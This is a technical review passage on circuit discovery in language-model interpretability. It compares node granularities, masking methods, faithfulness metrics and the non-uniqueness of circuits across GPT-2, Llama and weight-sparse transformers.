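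Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. This mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on every forward pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They also traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use it, and found that most neurons have a single role or one that clearly dominates. Language-model agents then wrote a description of each neuron. A judge model given only the description could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, but the comparison was with random text, which is easier than telling apart two passages on similar subjects. Activations simulated from the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron, though the simulation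 covers only strong activations.

### How sparse neurons are in larger models

The 92.2% comes from one model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss in 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep per token. The share of neurons kept falls as models grow, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grows 36-fold over the same range, so the number a token needs rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number per token rose with size in all four families of ordinary models tested, though only by a factor of 1.4 in one family.

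The Qwen model that Tigges and colleagues tested also looks less sparse when its shared expert is counted. This expert processes every token, and they had left it untouched. Including its neurons raises the share of active neurons that their rule keeps from 7.8% to about 18%. When all the neurons are ranked together, keeping 12% is enough to stay within the same loss limit.

These totals are compatible with Arora and colleagues' circuits of 200 neurons because the tests have different requirements. An agreement circuit has to preserve one contrast between two verb forms, with every other neuron held at its average activation. In the sparsity test, the remaining neurons have to preserve predictions on all kinds of text, with the others set to zero. A small circuit for one task is therefore weak evidence of how many neurons a model uses to write a sentence.

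Researchers disagree about where superposition occurs. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream, where compression is more necessary, but not among MLP neurons, where the interference would cause too much noise. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, argue that neurons are polysemantic, with each contributing to several features depending on context. Both sides agree that superposition occurs in the residual stream, where it affects edges whichever nodes a researcher chooses. All nodes communicate through the same few thousand dimensions, so two unrelated nodes can have a large virtual weight between them by accident. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many such weights connect pairs of features that were never active together in millions of tokens.

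## What is gained and lost by finer nodes

With neurons as nodes, a circuit can keep part of a layer instead of all of it, which makes the circuit for the greater-than task much more precise. The hand-made circuit contains all 12,288 neurons of the last four MLP layers. Haider and colleagues put masks on individual neurons and kept only 1,902 of these. Their circuit still favoured later years on 99.2% of test prompts.

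Finer nodes also make a circuit easier to use for modifying the model. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* that tools for pruning or selectively fine-tuning a model work on single neurons and single channels of attention heads. A score for a whole layer does not show which of its neurons to change.

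### How the cost grows

GPT-2 Small's 12 MLP layers form 66 pairs of an earlier and a later layer. If each layer is one node, these pairs are 66 edges. If each of the 36,864 neurons is a node, every pair of layers has $3{,}072^2$ edges, and the total is

$$66\times 3{,}072^2=622{,}854{,}144.$$

Splitting every node into $n$ parts multiplies the number of nodes by $n$ but the number of edges by $n^2$. The 458,752 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B have about 102 billion possible edges. Storing a four-byte mask for each edge would take 2.5 gigabytes for GPT-2 Small and 408 gigabytes for Llama, and the optimiser would need additional memory. These figures exclude edges to or from attention heads.

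How much extra computation finer nodes require depends on the search method. Exact patching takes one run per node, so scoring a layer's neurons takes 3,072 times as many runs as scoring the layer. A gradient method scores all neurons in the same backward pass, and a mask method needs only one extra number per neuron. Using neurons as nodes is therefore usually practical, provided the search does not also choose among the edges between them.

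Edge methods also need more memory than node masks, because they have to store all earlier outputs separately. By the end of GPT-2 Small, there are 157 of these outputs at each token position. A node mask mixes a node's clean and corrupted outputs once, before they enter the residual stream, so all later nodes read the same running total.

Even a tiny model has very many fine edges. Turner and colleagues took a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and wrote out all of the roughly 331 million direct connections between its tokens, positions, features and logits. Removing the 70% with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, but about 100 million connections remained. The size of a connection was a poor guide to its usefulness. For example, the largest one from the token "IN" promotes the ending "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. They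 estimate that preserving 90% of the total benefit would take 2.4% of the connections, or about 8 million, which is still more than the number of parameters in the model.

### Masks at six levels

Haider and colleagues avoid the cost of fine edges by searching over nodes only, from whole layers down to single units, in one training run. Their masks for GPT-2 Small fall into six groups:

| Level | Masks |
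|---|---|
| Attention layers | 12 |
| MLP layers | 12 |
| Attention heads | 144 |
| Channels within heads | 9,216 |
| MLP neurons | 36,864 |
| MLP output coordinates | 9,216 |
| **Total** | **55,464** |

During training, the masks at different levels multiply. If a layer's mask is 0.8, a head's 0.5 and a channel's 0.9, and each level mixes in the same corrupted activation, the channel passes on $0.8\times0.5\times0.9=0.36$ of its clean value. The size penalty counts the share of open masks within each level, so that the 36,864 neuron masks do not outweigh the 12 layer masks. Closing one MLP layer's mask therefore lowers the penalty as much as closing 3,072 neuron masks, since either change closes a twelfth of the masks at its level.

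After training, the program rounds every mask to 0 or 1 and removes everything inside any layer or head whose mask is 0. Otherwise, a neuron mask could stay at 1 inside a removed layer, where it has no effect, and still count toward the circuit's size.

Layer masks save effort, but each one keeps or removes many heads at once. The indirect-object circuit drops all attention heads in layers 8 and 11, counting from 0. In Wang and colleagues' hand-made circuit, layer 8 contains two of the four S-inhibition heads, and layer 11 contains one of the two negative name movers, which lower the correct name's score. A search with layer masks may drop two useful heads to remove ten useless ones. The missing negative name mover may help explain why this circuit's logit difference is 5.01, compared with 3.62 for the circuit from Edge Pruning, Bhaskar and colleagues' method of learning masks on edges.

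The paper describes the last two rows of the table as neurons in the MLP's first and second linear layers, but the second group must be the 768 coordinates of each layer's output. If that group had 3,072 units per layer, the total would be 83,112 masks. The published total is 55,465, one more than the sum above, and the paper's layer-by-layer tables confirm this reading.

Output coordinates, unlike neurons, do not belong to a privileged basis. Closing a coordinate removes one entry from the vector each neuron writes. If a neuron writes $(0.5,0.5,-0.5,0.5)$ and the search closes the last two coordinates, only $(0.5,0.5,0,0)$ still carries the clean prompt's information. The neuron still counts as kept, even though its effect on later layers has changed.

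The distinction also affects the paper's main claim. In their abstract, Haider and colleagues report pruning 59.8% more neurons than earlier methods in the least favourable setting, but that figure is the gap between 59.9% and 0.1% of output coordinates on the indirect-object task. For actual neurons, the smallest gap is 73.6 percentage points, so the abstract understates the result. The same ambiguity appears in the toolkit of Seth and colleagues, which treats output coordinates as MLP neurons by default and offers the hidden units as an option.

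### Results on GPT-2 and Llama

The table shows what remains of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads, 12 MLP layers and 36,864 MLP neurons after each search:

| Task | Method | Heads | MLP layers | MLP neurons | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | Edge Pruning | 82 | 12 | 36,864 | 0.169 |
| Indirect objects | Haider and colleagues | 34 | 6 | 9,735 | 0.466 |
| Pronouns | Edge Pruning | 40 | 12 | 36,864 | 0.070 |
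| Pronouns | Haider and colleagues | 32 | 3 | 3,291 | 0.337 |
| Greater-than | Edge Pruning | 36 | 12 | 36,864 | 0.044 |
| Greater-than | Haider and colleagues | 9 | 6 | 3,366 | 0.048 |

On the first two tasks, the smaller set of nodes is clearly less faithful. On indirect objects, with half the MLP layers and about three quarters of the neurons removed, the KL divergence is nearly three times as high. On the greater-than task, the circuit is much smaller and almost as faithful, and its six MLP layers include the four in the hand-made circuit. The comparison of heads on this task is uncertain because the paper's layer-by-layer table lists 74 heads for Edge Pruning instead of 36.

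Haider and colleagues infer from the remaining units that GPT-2 Small identifies indirect objects mainly through its MLP layers. The number of units is weak evidence for this because only the 34 remaining heads can move information about a name to the end of the sentence, since an MLP layer works on one token position at a time.

They also searched two Llama models:

| Model | Task | Heads kept | MLP layers kept | MLP neurons kept |
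|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Indirect objects | 58 of 512 | 12 of 16 | 23,193 of 131,072 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Pronouns | 32 of 512 | 10 of 16 | 25,320 of 131,072 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Indirect objects | 92 of 1,024 | 23 of 32 | 93,803 of 458,752 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Pronouns | 56 of 1,024 | 19 of 32 | 87,728 of 458,752 |

Haider and colleagues suggest that scale adds redundancy and does not require denser circuits, because the larger model could lose at least as large a share of its parts. The share of neurons kept is about a fifth in all four rows. But the larger model keeps three and a half to four times as many neurons, and the number matters more than the share to someone who wants to understand the circuit.

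In the 1B model's indirect-object circuit, some heads in the last two layers attend to the recipient and raise its score, while others lower the score of the repeated name, much as in GPT-2 Small. The labels for individual heads are not yet reliable, since the paper first lists heads 6 and 13 of the last layer as attending to the repeated name and later lists them as attending to the recipient.

In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 25 heads, the greater-than circuit keeps every head in four attention layers and none in the other 44, with a KL divergence of only 0.005. Haider and colleagues see this as extreme localisation. But the same task needed only nine heads in GPT-2 Small, so the layer masks alone may have determined the circuit, with the head masks removing nothing.

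### Time and memory

| Method | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Haider and colleagues | 350 seconds | 6.3 GB |
| Edge attribution patching | 21 seconds | 72.8 GB |
| Edge Pruning | 2,756 seconds | 33.4 GB |
| DiscoGP | 2,926 seconds | 17.6 GB |

The memory advantage over Edge Pruning comes from how the two methods store earlier outputs, but the advantage over edge attribution patching depends on batch size. Haider and colleagues attribute edge attribution patching's 72.8 gigabytes to loading the whole dataset as one batch, and smaller batches would need less memory.

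The running times are less certain. Those for edge attribution patching and Edge Pruning match, to the second, the ones Bhaskar and colleagues published for 200 examples, so Haider and colleagues probably took them from there. If so, the hardware may have differed. Their method did, however, search Llama 3.1 8B on a single graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory, whereas Edge Pruning used 32 larger processors for CodeLlama-13B, a model less than twice the size.

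### Converting nodes to edges and back

To compare circuits of nodes with circuits of edges, Haider and colleagues needed a common measure of size. They used two rules:

- For an edge method, a node counts as removed only if it is isolated, with no remaining path to the output. An attention head counts as kept only if its value input is.
- For their own method, every remaining node counts as connected to every later one.

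The first rule puts edge methods at a disadvantage. The MLP layer in block 5 of GPT-2 Small has 78 incoming and 223 outgoing edges. Edge Pruning could remove 299 of these 301 edges, and the layer would still count as kept, along with all 3,072 of its neurons. Edge Pruning has no masks on neurons, so its score of zero for neurons removed is guaranteed in any MLP layer that keeps even one connection.

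The second rule puts node methods at a disadvantage, since some of the edges it assumes are surely unnecessary. It gives 1,964 edges for the 34 heads and six MLP layers of the indirect-object circuit, or 6.0% of the 32,491 in the full graph. Haider and colleagues report 6.3% because they count links inside heads differently.

| Task | Edges removed, Edge Pruning | Edges removed, Haider and colleagues |
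|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 94.8% | 93.7% |
| Pronouns | 98.9% | 94.7% |
| Greater-than | 98.8% | 99.2% |

Edge Pruning's circuits have fewer edges and are more faithful on two of the three tasks, but Haider and colleagues' circuits have fewer nodes on all three. Both counts are valid. The edge count measures how much communication between components a task needs, and the node count measures how many units take part.

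The edge figures also understate how many connections a node method leaves untested. They count connections between heads and whole MLP layers, which gives the circuit about 2,000 edges. But the circuit consists of neurons, and its 9,735 neurons in six layers have 39 million possible connections among them. The search tested no edges individually at either granularity. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that their masks do not show which nodes exchange information.

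Pruning edges after nodes can recover some of the connections between components, but not between neurons. When Haider and colleagues added this second stage, the share of edges removed rose from 93.4% to 97.1% on the indirect-object task and from 95.2% to 98.8% on the pronoun task. It needed at most 1.3 gigabytes of extra memory, since few nodes were left. Gu and colleagues use the same idea in their two-stage search, which discards unpromising edges using little compute before pruning the rest more carefully.

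### Many masks and few examples

Haider and colleagues trained 55,465 masks on 200 indirect-object prompts, or about 277 masks per prompt. With that many masks, the search could select units that only happen to work on those prompts. The circuit was right on 95.8% of 1,000 other prompts, which is some evidence against this. But both sets of prompts come from the same 30 sentence templates, so the test doesn't measure whether the circuit would work on sentences built differently.

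They also repeated the search on Llama 3.2 1B from five random starts and found very similar circuits. This shows that the result depends little on the starting point, but all five runs used the same task data. The paper also contains two indirect-object circuits for GPT-2 Small that have nearly the same number of edges but behave differently. The one in the main comparison has a KL divergence of 0.466 and a logit difference of 5.0, while the one used to start the edge-pruning experiment has 0.644 and 7.9.

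Scores for finer nodes can also be harder to train. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora and colleagues ran the same search over components, edges, neurons and features. For components, they had to tune only the learning rate, and a wide range of values worked. For finer nodes, they also had to change a setting of the Adam optimiser. By default, Adam moves every score by about the same amount per step, so noise moves the scores of irrelevant nodes about as fast as real effects move the scores of useful ones. This does little harm with a few hundred components, but with hundreds of thousands of neurons, most of them irrelevant, the search needs more data to tell the two apart.

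### Pruning single weights

The finest possible unit is a single weight. DiscoGP learns masks for weights and edges together. Yu, Niu and colleagues introduced it in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (2024) because masking weights alone does not simplify the graph. On the indirect-object task, weight masks alone removed 98% of the weights in GPT-2 Small, but 94% of the nodes kept some weights and all the edges remained. The published version, *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2025), calls a combined selection of edges and weights a "sheaf".

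DiscoGP minimises a sum of three terms:

$$-\sum_i \log p_C(\hat y_i\mid x_i)\;-\;\lambda_c\sum_i\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac1K\log p_{G\setminus C}(y_k\mid x_i)\;+\;\lambda_s\,(d_{\text{weights}}+d_{\text{edges}}).$$

The first term rewards the circuit for giving the full model's top answer $\hat y_i$. The second rewards the rest of the model for assigning similar probabilities to the $K$ possible answers once the circuit is removed. The third penalises the fractions of weights and edges kept. Everything outside the circuit is set to zero during the search and in the test.

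Yu and colleagues argue for zeros on the grounds that replacement activations still carry information about the original prompt. They measured how similar the activations on each edge were before and after replacement. For indirect objects, the average cosine similarity was 0.996 with activations from a corrupted prompt and 0.943 with means, compared with 0.597 for an unrelated sentence. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way.)

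However, high similarity does not show that information about the answer is preserved. The vectors $(100,1)$ and $(100,-1)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.9998. If the first coordinate is the same on every prompt and the second carries the answer, replacing one vector with the other reverses all the information about the answer. A good corrupted prompt should produce similar activations anyway.

Their second argument is that earlier circuits fail when run alone. On the indirect-object task, where guessing between the two names gives 50%, they found:

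| Method | Weights kept | Edges kept | Accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 100% | 2.45% | 51.6% |
| Masks on weights | 1.87% | 100% | 98.4% |
| DiscoGP, edges only | 100% | 2.97% | 100% |
| DiscoGP, weights and edges | 1.79% | 2.03% | 100% |

ACDC's circuit did even worse on factual questions, with 0.1% accuracy against DiscoGP's 98.5%. These results show that ACDC's circuits cannot do the tasks without the rest of the model. But ACDC searched with corrupted activations, so its circuits can leave out parts that do the same thing on the original and corrupted prompts, and the test then set those parts to zero. Running ACDC's search with zeros as well would have separated the effect of the algorithm from the effect of the ablation.

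DiscoGP's success also depends on the measure. Yu and colleagues report a KL divergence of 0.02 for its indirect-object circuit, but they compare only the probabilities of the possible answers. Haider and colleagues ran DiscoGP on their own prompts, compared probabilities across the whole vocabulary, and measured 6.69. Yu and colleagues consider the narrower measure fairer, because a circuit for one task need not preserve unrelated behaviour. However, that measure doesn't test whether the circuit explains why GPT-2 predicts a name rather than some other kind of word.

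Masking individual weights produces circuits that are very sparse but too large for a person to read. GPT-2 Small has about 85 million weights outside its embeddings, so a circuit that keeps 1.79% of them still has about 1.5 million.

The selected weights also vary between similar tasks. Yu and colleagues compared the circuits for pronoun agreement in number ("themselves") and in gender ("herself"). The circuits shared 18.3% of their combined edges but only 0.9% of their combined weights. Yu and colleagues conjecture that edges guide a function while weights store the information it needs. A simpler explanation for the overlap in weights is chance, since two random selections of 3% of the weights, about the average size for these tasks, would share 1.5% of their combined total. The overlap in weights is therefore no evidence that the tasks share anything. The overlap in edges is more than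 ten times what chance would give.

### Models trained to have few weights

Single weights are hard to interpret in an ordinary model because each one takes part in many computations. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, changed the model rather than the method of searching for circuits. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

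In the weight-sparse models, nodes are single neurons, single attention channels, and single coordinates that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is one nonzero weight. The simplest possible MLP circuit therefore has three nodes (a coordinate read, a neuron, and a coordinate written) and two edges. Treating output coordinates as nodes is easier to defend here than in GPT-2, because a layer with so few weights can write to only a few of them.

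Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each with two possible answers. To find circuits, they learned masks over the nodes, replaced the activations of removed nodes with their means, and looked for the smallest circuit that reached a target loss. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model that predicts code equally well. Ablating only a circuit's few nodes severely damaged performance.

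One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value.
3. At the end of the string, the head's query is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type, which determines the closing mark.

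The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges to the rest of the model, and this circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues therefore think a person could find the circuit by reading the weights, without task data.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all earlier tokens, and a later head checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over ten tokens but only 0.05 over forty, so this account predicts that the model will mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The complete model does make this mistake, and so do ordinary models of similar ability. A circuit of whole heads and layers could hardly have led to such a specific prediction.

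*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests whether each nonzero weight in a weight-sparse transformer has a short explanation that fits it, and finds that a substantial fraction do. Such weights are far less common in ordinary models, including Pythia-70M.

Gao and colleagues estimate that these more readable sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and use as ordinary models of the same ability. They do not expect the method to reach the most capable models, and they have not yet kept models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Turner and colleagues cite a replication by Drori, who found that small, readable circuits in such models can be unfaithful to what the model computes.

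Gao and colleagues also tried to explain an existing ordinary model by training a sparse model to match its computations, along with maps called bridges that translate activations between the two at each layer. Changing the "type of quotation mark" signal in the sparse model and translating the change through the bridges made the ordinary model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker on a second task. They call these results preliminary.

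### How much a person can read

Gao and colleagues chose three tasks that seemed simple, and interpreting each circuit still took about one researcher-day, including time spent removing superfluous nodes by hand. Even the bracket circuit was somewhat larger than its diagram. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and the parts left out of the diagram have another 1,217.

At this pace, a person could not feasibly analyse a circuit with thousands of nodes. Even at one neuron a minute, labelling the 9,735 neurons in Haider and colleagues' indirect-object circuit would take about four working weeks, and the connections would still be unexplained. Gao and colleagues expect that complex behaviour in capable models will produce very large circuits at this granularity, and that people may need automated tools to understand them. They also acknowledge that some behaviour may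 have no simple description at any granularity.

### Matching the nodes to the question

| Question | Suitable nodes |
|---|---|
| How does information get from one word to another? | Attention heads with separate query, key and value inputs, and the edges between them |
| At which words does a component matter? | The same, with separate nodes for each token position |
| What does an MLP layer contribute to the task? | Neurons or learned features within that layer |
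| Which parts should someone edit, prune or fine-tune? | Neurons and head channels |
| Do two tasks use the same machinery? | Edges between components, compared with the overlap expected by chance |
| What exactly is the algorithm, step by step? | Single weights, in a small model trained to be sparse |

Node granularity can vary within a model. In the indirect-object task, a researcher could keep attention heads whole where their role is already clear and divide only the MLP layers into neurons. Another option is to run a coarse search first and use it to choose which parts to divide, which keeps the number of fine edges manageable. Dividing just two of GPT-2 Small's MLP layers into neurons gives 9.4 million possible edges between them, while dividing every MLP layer gives 623 million.

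## Whether a small, faithful subgraph is the mechanism

A researcher who has found a small, faithful circuit usually wants to conclude that the circuit is how the model does the task. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The circuit's output matches the full model's when an experimenter ablates everything else.
2. The circuit's parts do the same work under ablation as in the intact model.
3. No other circuit does equally well and supports a different account.
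4. The prompts pick out one behaviour, which the model produces in the same way each time.

A faithfulness score measures only how closely the circuit's outputs match the full model's, and Miller and colleagues showed that the score depends on the ablation and the metric. A good average can also hide failures on particular prompts. Makou and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Niels uit de Bos and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who found that the indirect-object circuit fails systematically on some ordinary inputs. The other three premises need separate evidence.

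### A circuit of three edges

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a circuit for indirect objects in GPT-2 Small that consists of a single path. It runs from the token embeddings to MLP layer 0, then to the value input of attention head 7 in layer 10, and then to the output. When all edges except these three are set to zero, the model ranks the right name above the wrong one on 86.7% of prompts.

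Wang and colleagues had identified this head as one of the two negative name movers, which normally attend to the right name and lower its score. In the three-edge circuit, the head's query and key inputs are zero at every position, so it attends equally to all the words so far. John occurs twice and Mary once, so John has about twice as much influence on the head's output. If the head still lowers the score of each name it attends to, it lowers John's more, and Mary ends up with the higher score. This is the most likely explanation of the circuit's success, and it would mean that the head produces the right answer in the circuit but lowers that answer's score in the intact model.

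One result does not fit this explanation easily. When Chen and colleagues removed any one of the three edges from the full model, accuracy stayed above 99.7%, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. Removing the connections of a head that only works against the right answer should not lower accuracy so much.

The circuit passed an accuracy test. A test using KL divergence over the whole vocabulary would be harder to pass, but it would also compare only outputs, so it could not establish that the circuit's parts behave as they do in the full model.

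### How ablation changes what the kept parts receive

A component kept in a circuit can behave differently than it does in the full model because some of its inputs come from ablated components. Suppose a kept neuron computes $\max(0,\,s+b)$, where $s$ is 1 for one answer and −1 for the other, and $b$ comes from outside the circuit and is 2 on the clean prompts. In the full model, the neuron outputs 3 or 1. With $b$ set to zero, it outputs 1 or 0, so the gap between the two answers halves, although the circuit still carries all the information about the answer. Replacing $b$ with its value from another prompt has the same effect if that value is 0.

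Geng and colleagues call this change in the inputs "context distortion." Some circuits depend on outside signals more than others, so the distortion lowers their scores by different amounts and can change which of two circuits looks better.

To measure how often this happens, they started from published circuits for four tasks in trained models: indirect objects, greater-than, docstrings and acronyms. They added ten tasks from InterpBench, whose small models have known mechanisms. For each circuit they made rivals of exactly the same size by removing some of its edges, from a single one up to 75%, and adding the same number from outside. (For acronyms, they exchanged whole heads.)

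Every circuit then received two scores on separate sets of 100 prompts. Its faithfulness score was its KL divergence from the full model. Its behavioural score, measured under interchange ablation with activations from three other prompts, was the share of its answers that matched the full model's or, for greater-than, the share that were later than the start year. Geng and colleagues count a pair of circuits as misranked if the one with the better behavioural score has the worse KL divergence.

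The table shows the share of misranked pairs among the rivals, depending on the ablation used for the KL divergence:

| Task | Interchange | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Docstrings | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

On the greater-than task, KL divergence under zero ablation does slightly worse than chance at ranking the better of two circuits higher. When it misranks a pair, the circuit it ranks higher has a behavioural score 25.5 percentage points lower on average than the other.

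The behavioural score is itself measured under ablation. The rise from 4.4% to 53.4% compares a score under zero ablation with a behavioural score under interchange ablation. It shows that the two ablations often rank circuits differently, but a researcher who trusted zero ablation could argue that the behavioural score is wrong. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers under their test without being the model's mechanism.

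The interchange column avoids this problem because both scores there use the same kind of ablation. Its misrankings are mostly small. On these four tasks, a behavioural score uses about 300 answers (three replacements for each of 100 prompts), so one answer changes it by a third of a point. The median loss from following the KL divergence was one point, or about three answers, and the loss was five points or more in only 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs. Some of the smaller misrankings may reflect chance or the difference between comparing whole distributions and comparing top answers.

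### Misranking among discovered circuits

Geng and colleagues then ran four search methods 30 times on each task and compared circuits that the same method had found. Besides EAP, EAP-IG and ACDC, they used Edge-SP, a version of subnetwork probing that learns masks on edges. On the four tasks in trained models, the results were:

| Method | Misranked, interchange | Average loss | Misranked, zero | Average loss |
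|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points | 44.1% | 4.1 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points | 37.6% | 1.4 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points | 39.9% | 1.4 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points | 42.9% | 11.8 points |

Misranking is more common here than among the edited circuits, perhaps because circuits from the same method tend to be similar in quality and so harder to rank. Using logit difference or probability difference instead of KL divergence gave similar rates of 16–18% under interchange ablation.

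To test whether context distortion causes these errors, they selected 100 misranked pairs in which the KL divergence preferred the worse circuit on both sets of prompts. The behavioural scores in each pair differed by at least half a point, and by 3.4 points on average. They then restored the normal signals on some connections outside the circuits, leaving the circuits unchanged. They tried up to 50 selections of connections for each pair, and counted a success only if a selection that corrected the ranking on one set of prompts also corrected it on the other.

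They succeeded for 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 from interchange ablation. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough, typically the inputs of a single node.

This is good evidence that the ranking depends on signals from outside the circuit, but weaker evidence that restoring those signals favours the better circuit in particular. With 50 attempts, the same search might also reverse many correct rankings, and running it on correctly ranked pairs would show whether it does. The restored signals can also carry information about the answer that neither circuit would have computed, so Geng and colleagues offer restoration as a diagnosis, not as a new way to score circuits.

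### Many circuits in a tiny network

Even if a circuit's parts work normally, a different circuit might do equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied this in a network small enough that they could list every possible circuit. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that each reproduce the network's answers perfectly on their own.

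They then tried to read each circuit as a series of logic gates, and found an average of 536 readings per circuit that fit the neurons' activations. A neuron can have several readings because its activation can be split at different points. If a neuron outputs 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 2 when both are 1, a threshold of 0.5 makes it an OR gate and a threshold of 1.5 makes it an AND gate.

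These counts are higher than the number of rival explanations a careful researcher would face. The 85 circuits can include both a small circuit and larger ones that contain it, and apart from random noise, XOR has only four different inputs to get right. But Méloux and colleagues also ran a stricter test, in which they took two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that respond to interventions exactly as the algorithm's variables would. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

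The median number of explanations, each combining a circuit with a reading of it, rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. This gives some reason to hope that a language model, which has to do many things with the same parts, allows fewer explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not apply to language models, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

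### Two circuits for indirect objects

Chen and colleagues looked for alternative circuits for the same task in GPT-2 Small. They found one circuit with DiscoGP, which learns masks under zero ablation, and then searched again with a penalty on every edge in the first circuit. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both always rank the right name above the wrong one. They share only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the distinct edges in the two circuits.

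Chen and colleagues describe this overlap as close to chance. Two random selections of these sizes from the model's 32,491 edges would share about 46 edges. The real circuits share twice as many, even though the search penalised every shared edge.

The paper also reports 20 circuits for the task, with only 11 edges common to all of them. These edges look very much like a common core, though the paper presents the small overlap as evidence against one. They reach more than 90% accuracy by themselves, and 20 random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no edge common to all of them.

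Chen and colleagues reply that even the three most important edges, which form the path through head 7, are dispensable, but the search succeeded without them only when the researchers handled each order of the names separately. A fixed order makes the task easier because, if the right answer is always the first name, a circuit can select it by position without detecting which name occurs twice. Removing the three edges from the circuits already found cut average accuracy to 52.3%, and a search that could not use them found no circuit for the full task with an accuracy above 80%.

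Their strongest claim is that the alternative circuits are all active during normal operation, not backups. A circuit's accuracy in isolation cannot establish this, because a search under zero ablation can assemble parts into a computation that the intact model never performs. One of their measurements is also evidence against the two circuits being independent mechanisms. Removing the smaller circuit leaves 1,193 of the larger circuit's 1,289 edges, yet accuracy falls to 46.2%. Either the 96 shared edges are vital, or the larger circuit works only when the rest of the model is ablated.

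### Why alternatives should be common

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect many circuits with little overlap. If each edge adds a fixed amount to the logit difference, a circuit's logit difference is the sum over its edges. There are far more possible circuits than distinguishable sums, so many circuits must have sums that are indistinguishable.

For example, there are 184,756 ways to choose a circuit of 10 edges out of 20. If each edge adds between 0 and 1 to the logit difference, every circuit's total lies between 0 and 10. If we divide that range into 1,000 intervals of width 0.01, at least one interval contains 185 or more circuits. Their logit differences are within 0.01 of each other, and if those differences are well above zero, all of these circuits give the right answer.

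The argument assumes that the edges' contributions add up, at least approximately, and this assumption fails when one edge matters only in the presence of another. The argument also proves only that different sets of edges can have the same effect on the output, and does not prove that they are different explanations.

### Different edges, same computation

Makou and colleagues addressed that question with a copying task. The prompt contains a series of random words followed by the beginning of the same series, which the model has to continue. They ran ACDC separately on rare, intermediate and common words in five Pythia models, with three runs for each condition, and obtained 75 circuits.

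Most of the variation between circuits came from the search or the sample of words, although the circuits looked specialised for word frequency. In the largest model, which has 1.4 billion parameters, two circuits for words of different frequency shared an average of 37% of their combined edges, and two circuits for words of the same frequency shared only 38%.

They then tested whether edges found for only one frequency helped specifically with that frequency. These edges did nothing on their own. When added to the edges common to all conditions, they helped with other frequencies 81–97% as much as with their own. In the four larger models, edges that appeared in most conditions were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The copying mechanism in which previous-token heads feed induction heads was almost entirely common to all conditions.

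A control experiment makes this more convincing. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised answer, and confirmed that the rules relied on different components. Their tests detected this difference. The tests found no difference on the copying task, although they did not check for differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

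Low overlap between two circuits is weak evidence that they implement different mechanisms, because the circuits may differ in edges that provide general support but agree on the steps that a person would describe. This could be true of Chen and colleagues' circuits, but nobody can tell until someone describes the steps in each.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) extends the search for alternatives to groups of neurons in trained language models from three families. It tests every subset of a chosen group on natural-language questions. Several subsets often work equally well when the model is uncertain about its answer, but less often when it is confident. The paper also reports that the results of zero ablation and interchange ablation disagreed completely for the same neurons.

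### What stability can show

Some learned masks vary much less. Haider and colleagues ran their node search from five random starts and got very similar circuits, which they take as a sign that the search keeps recovering the same circuit.

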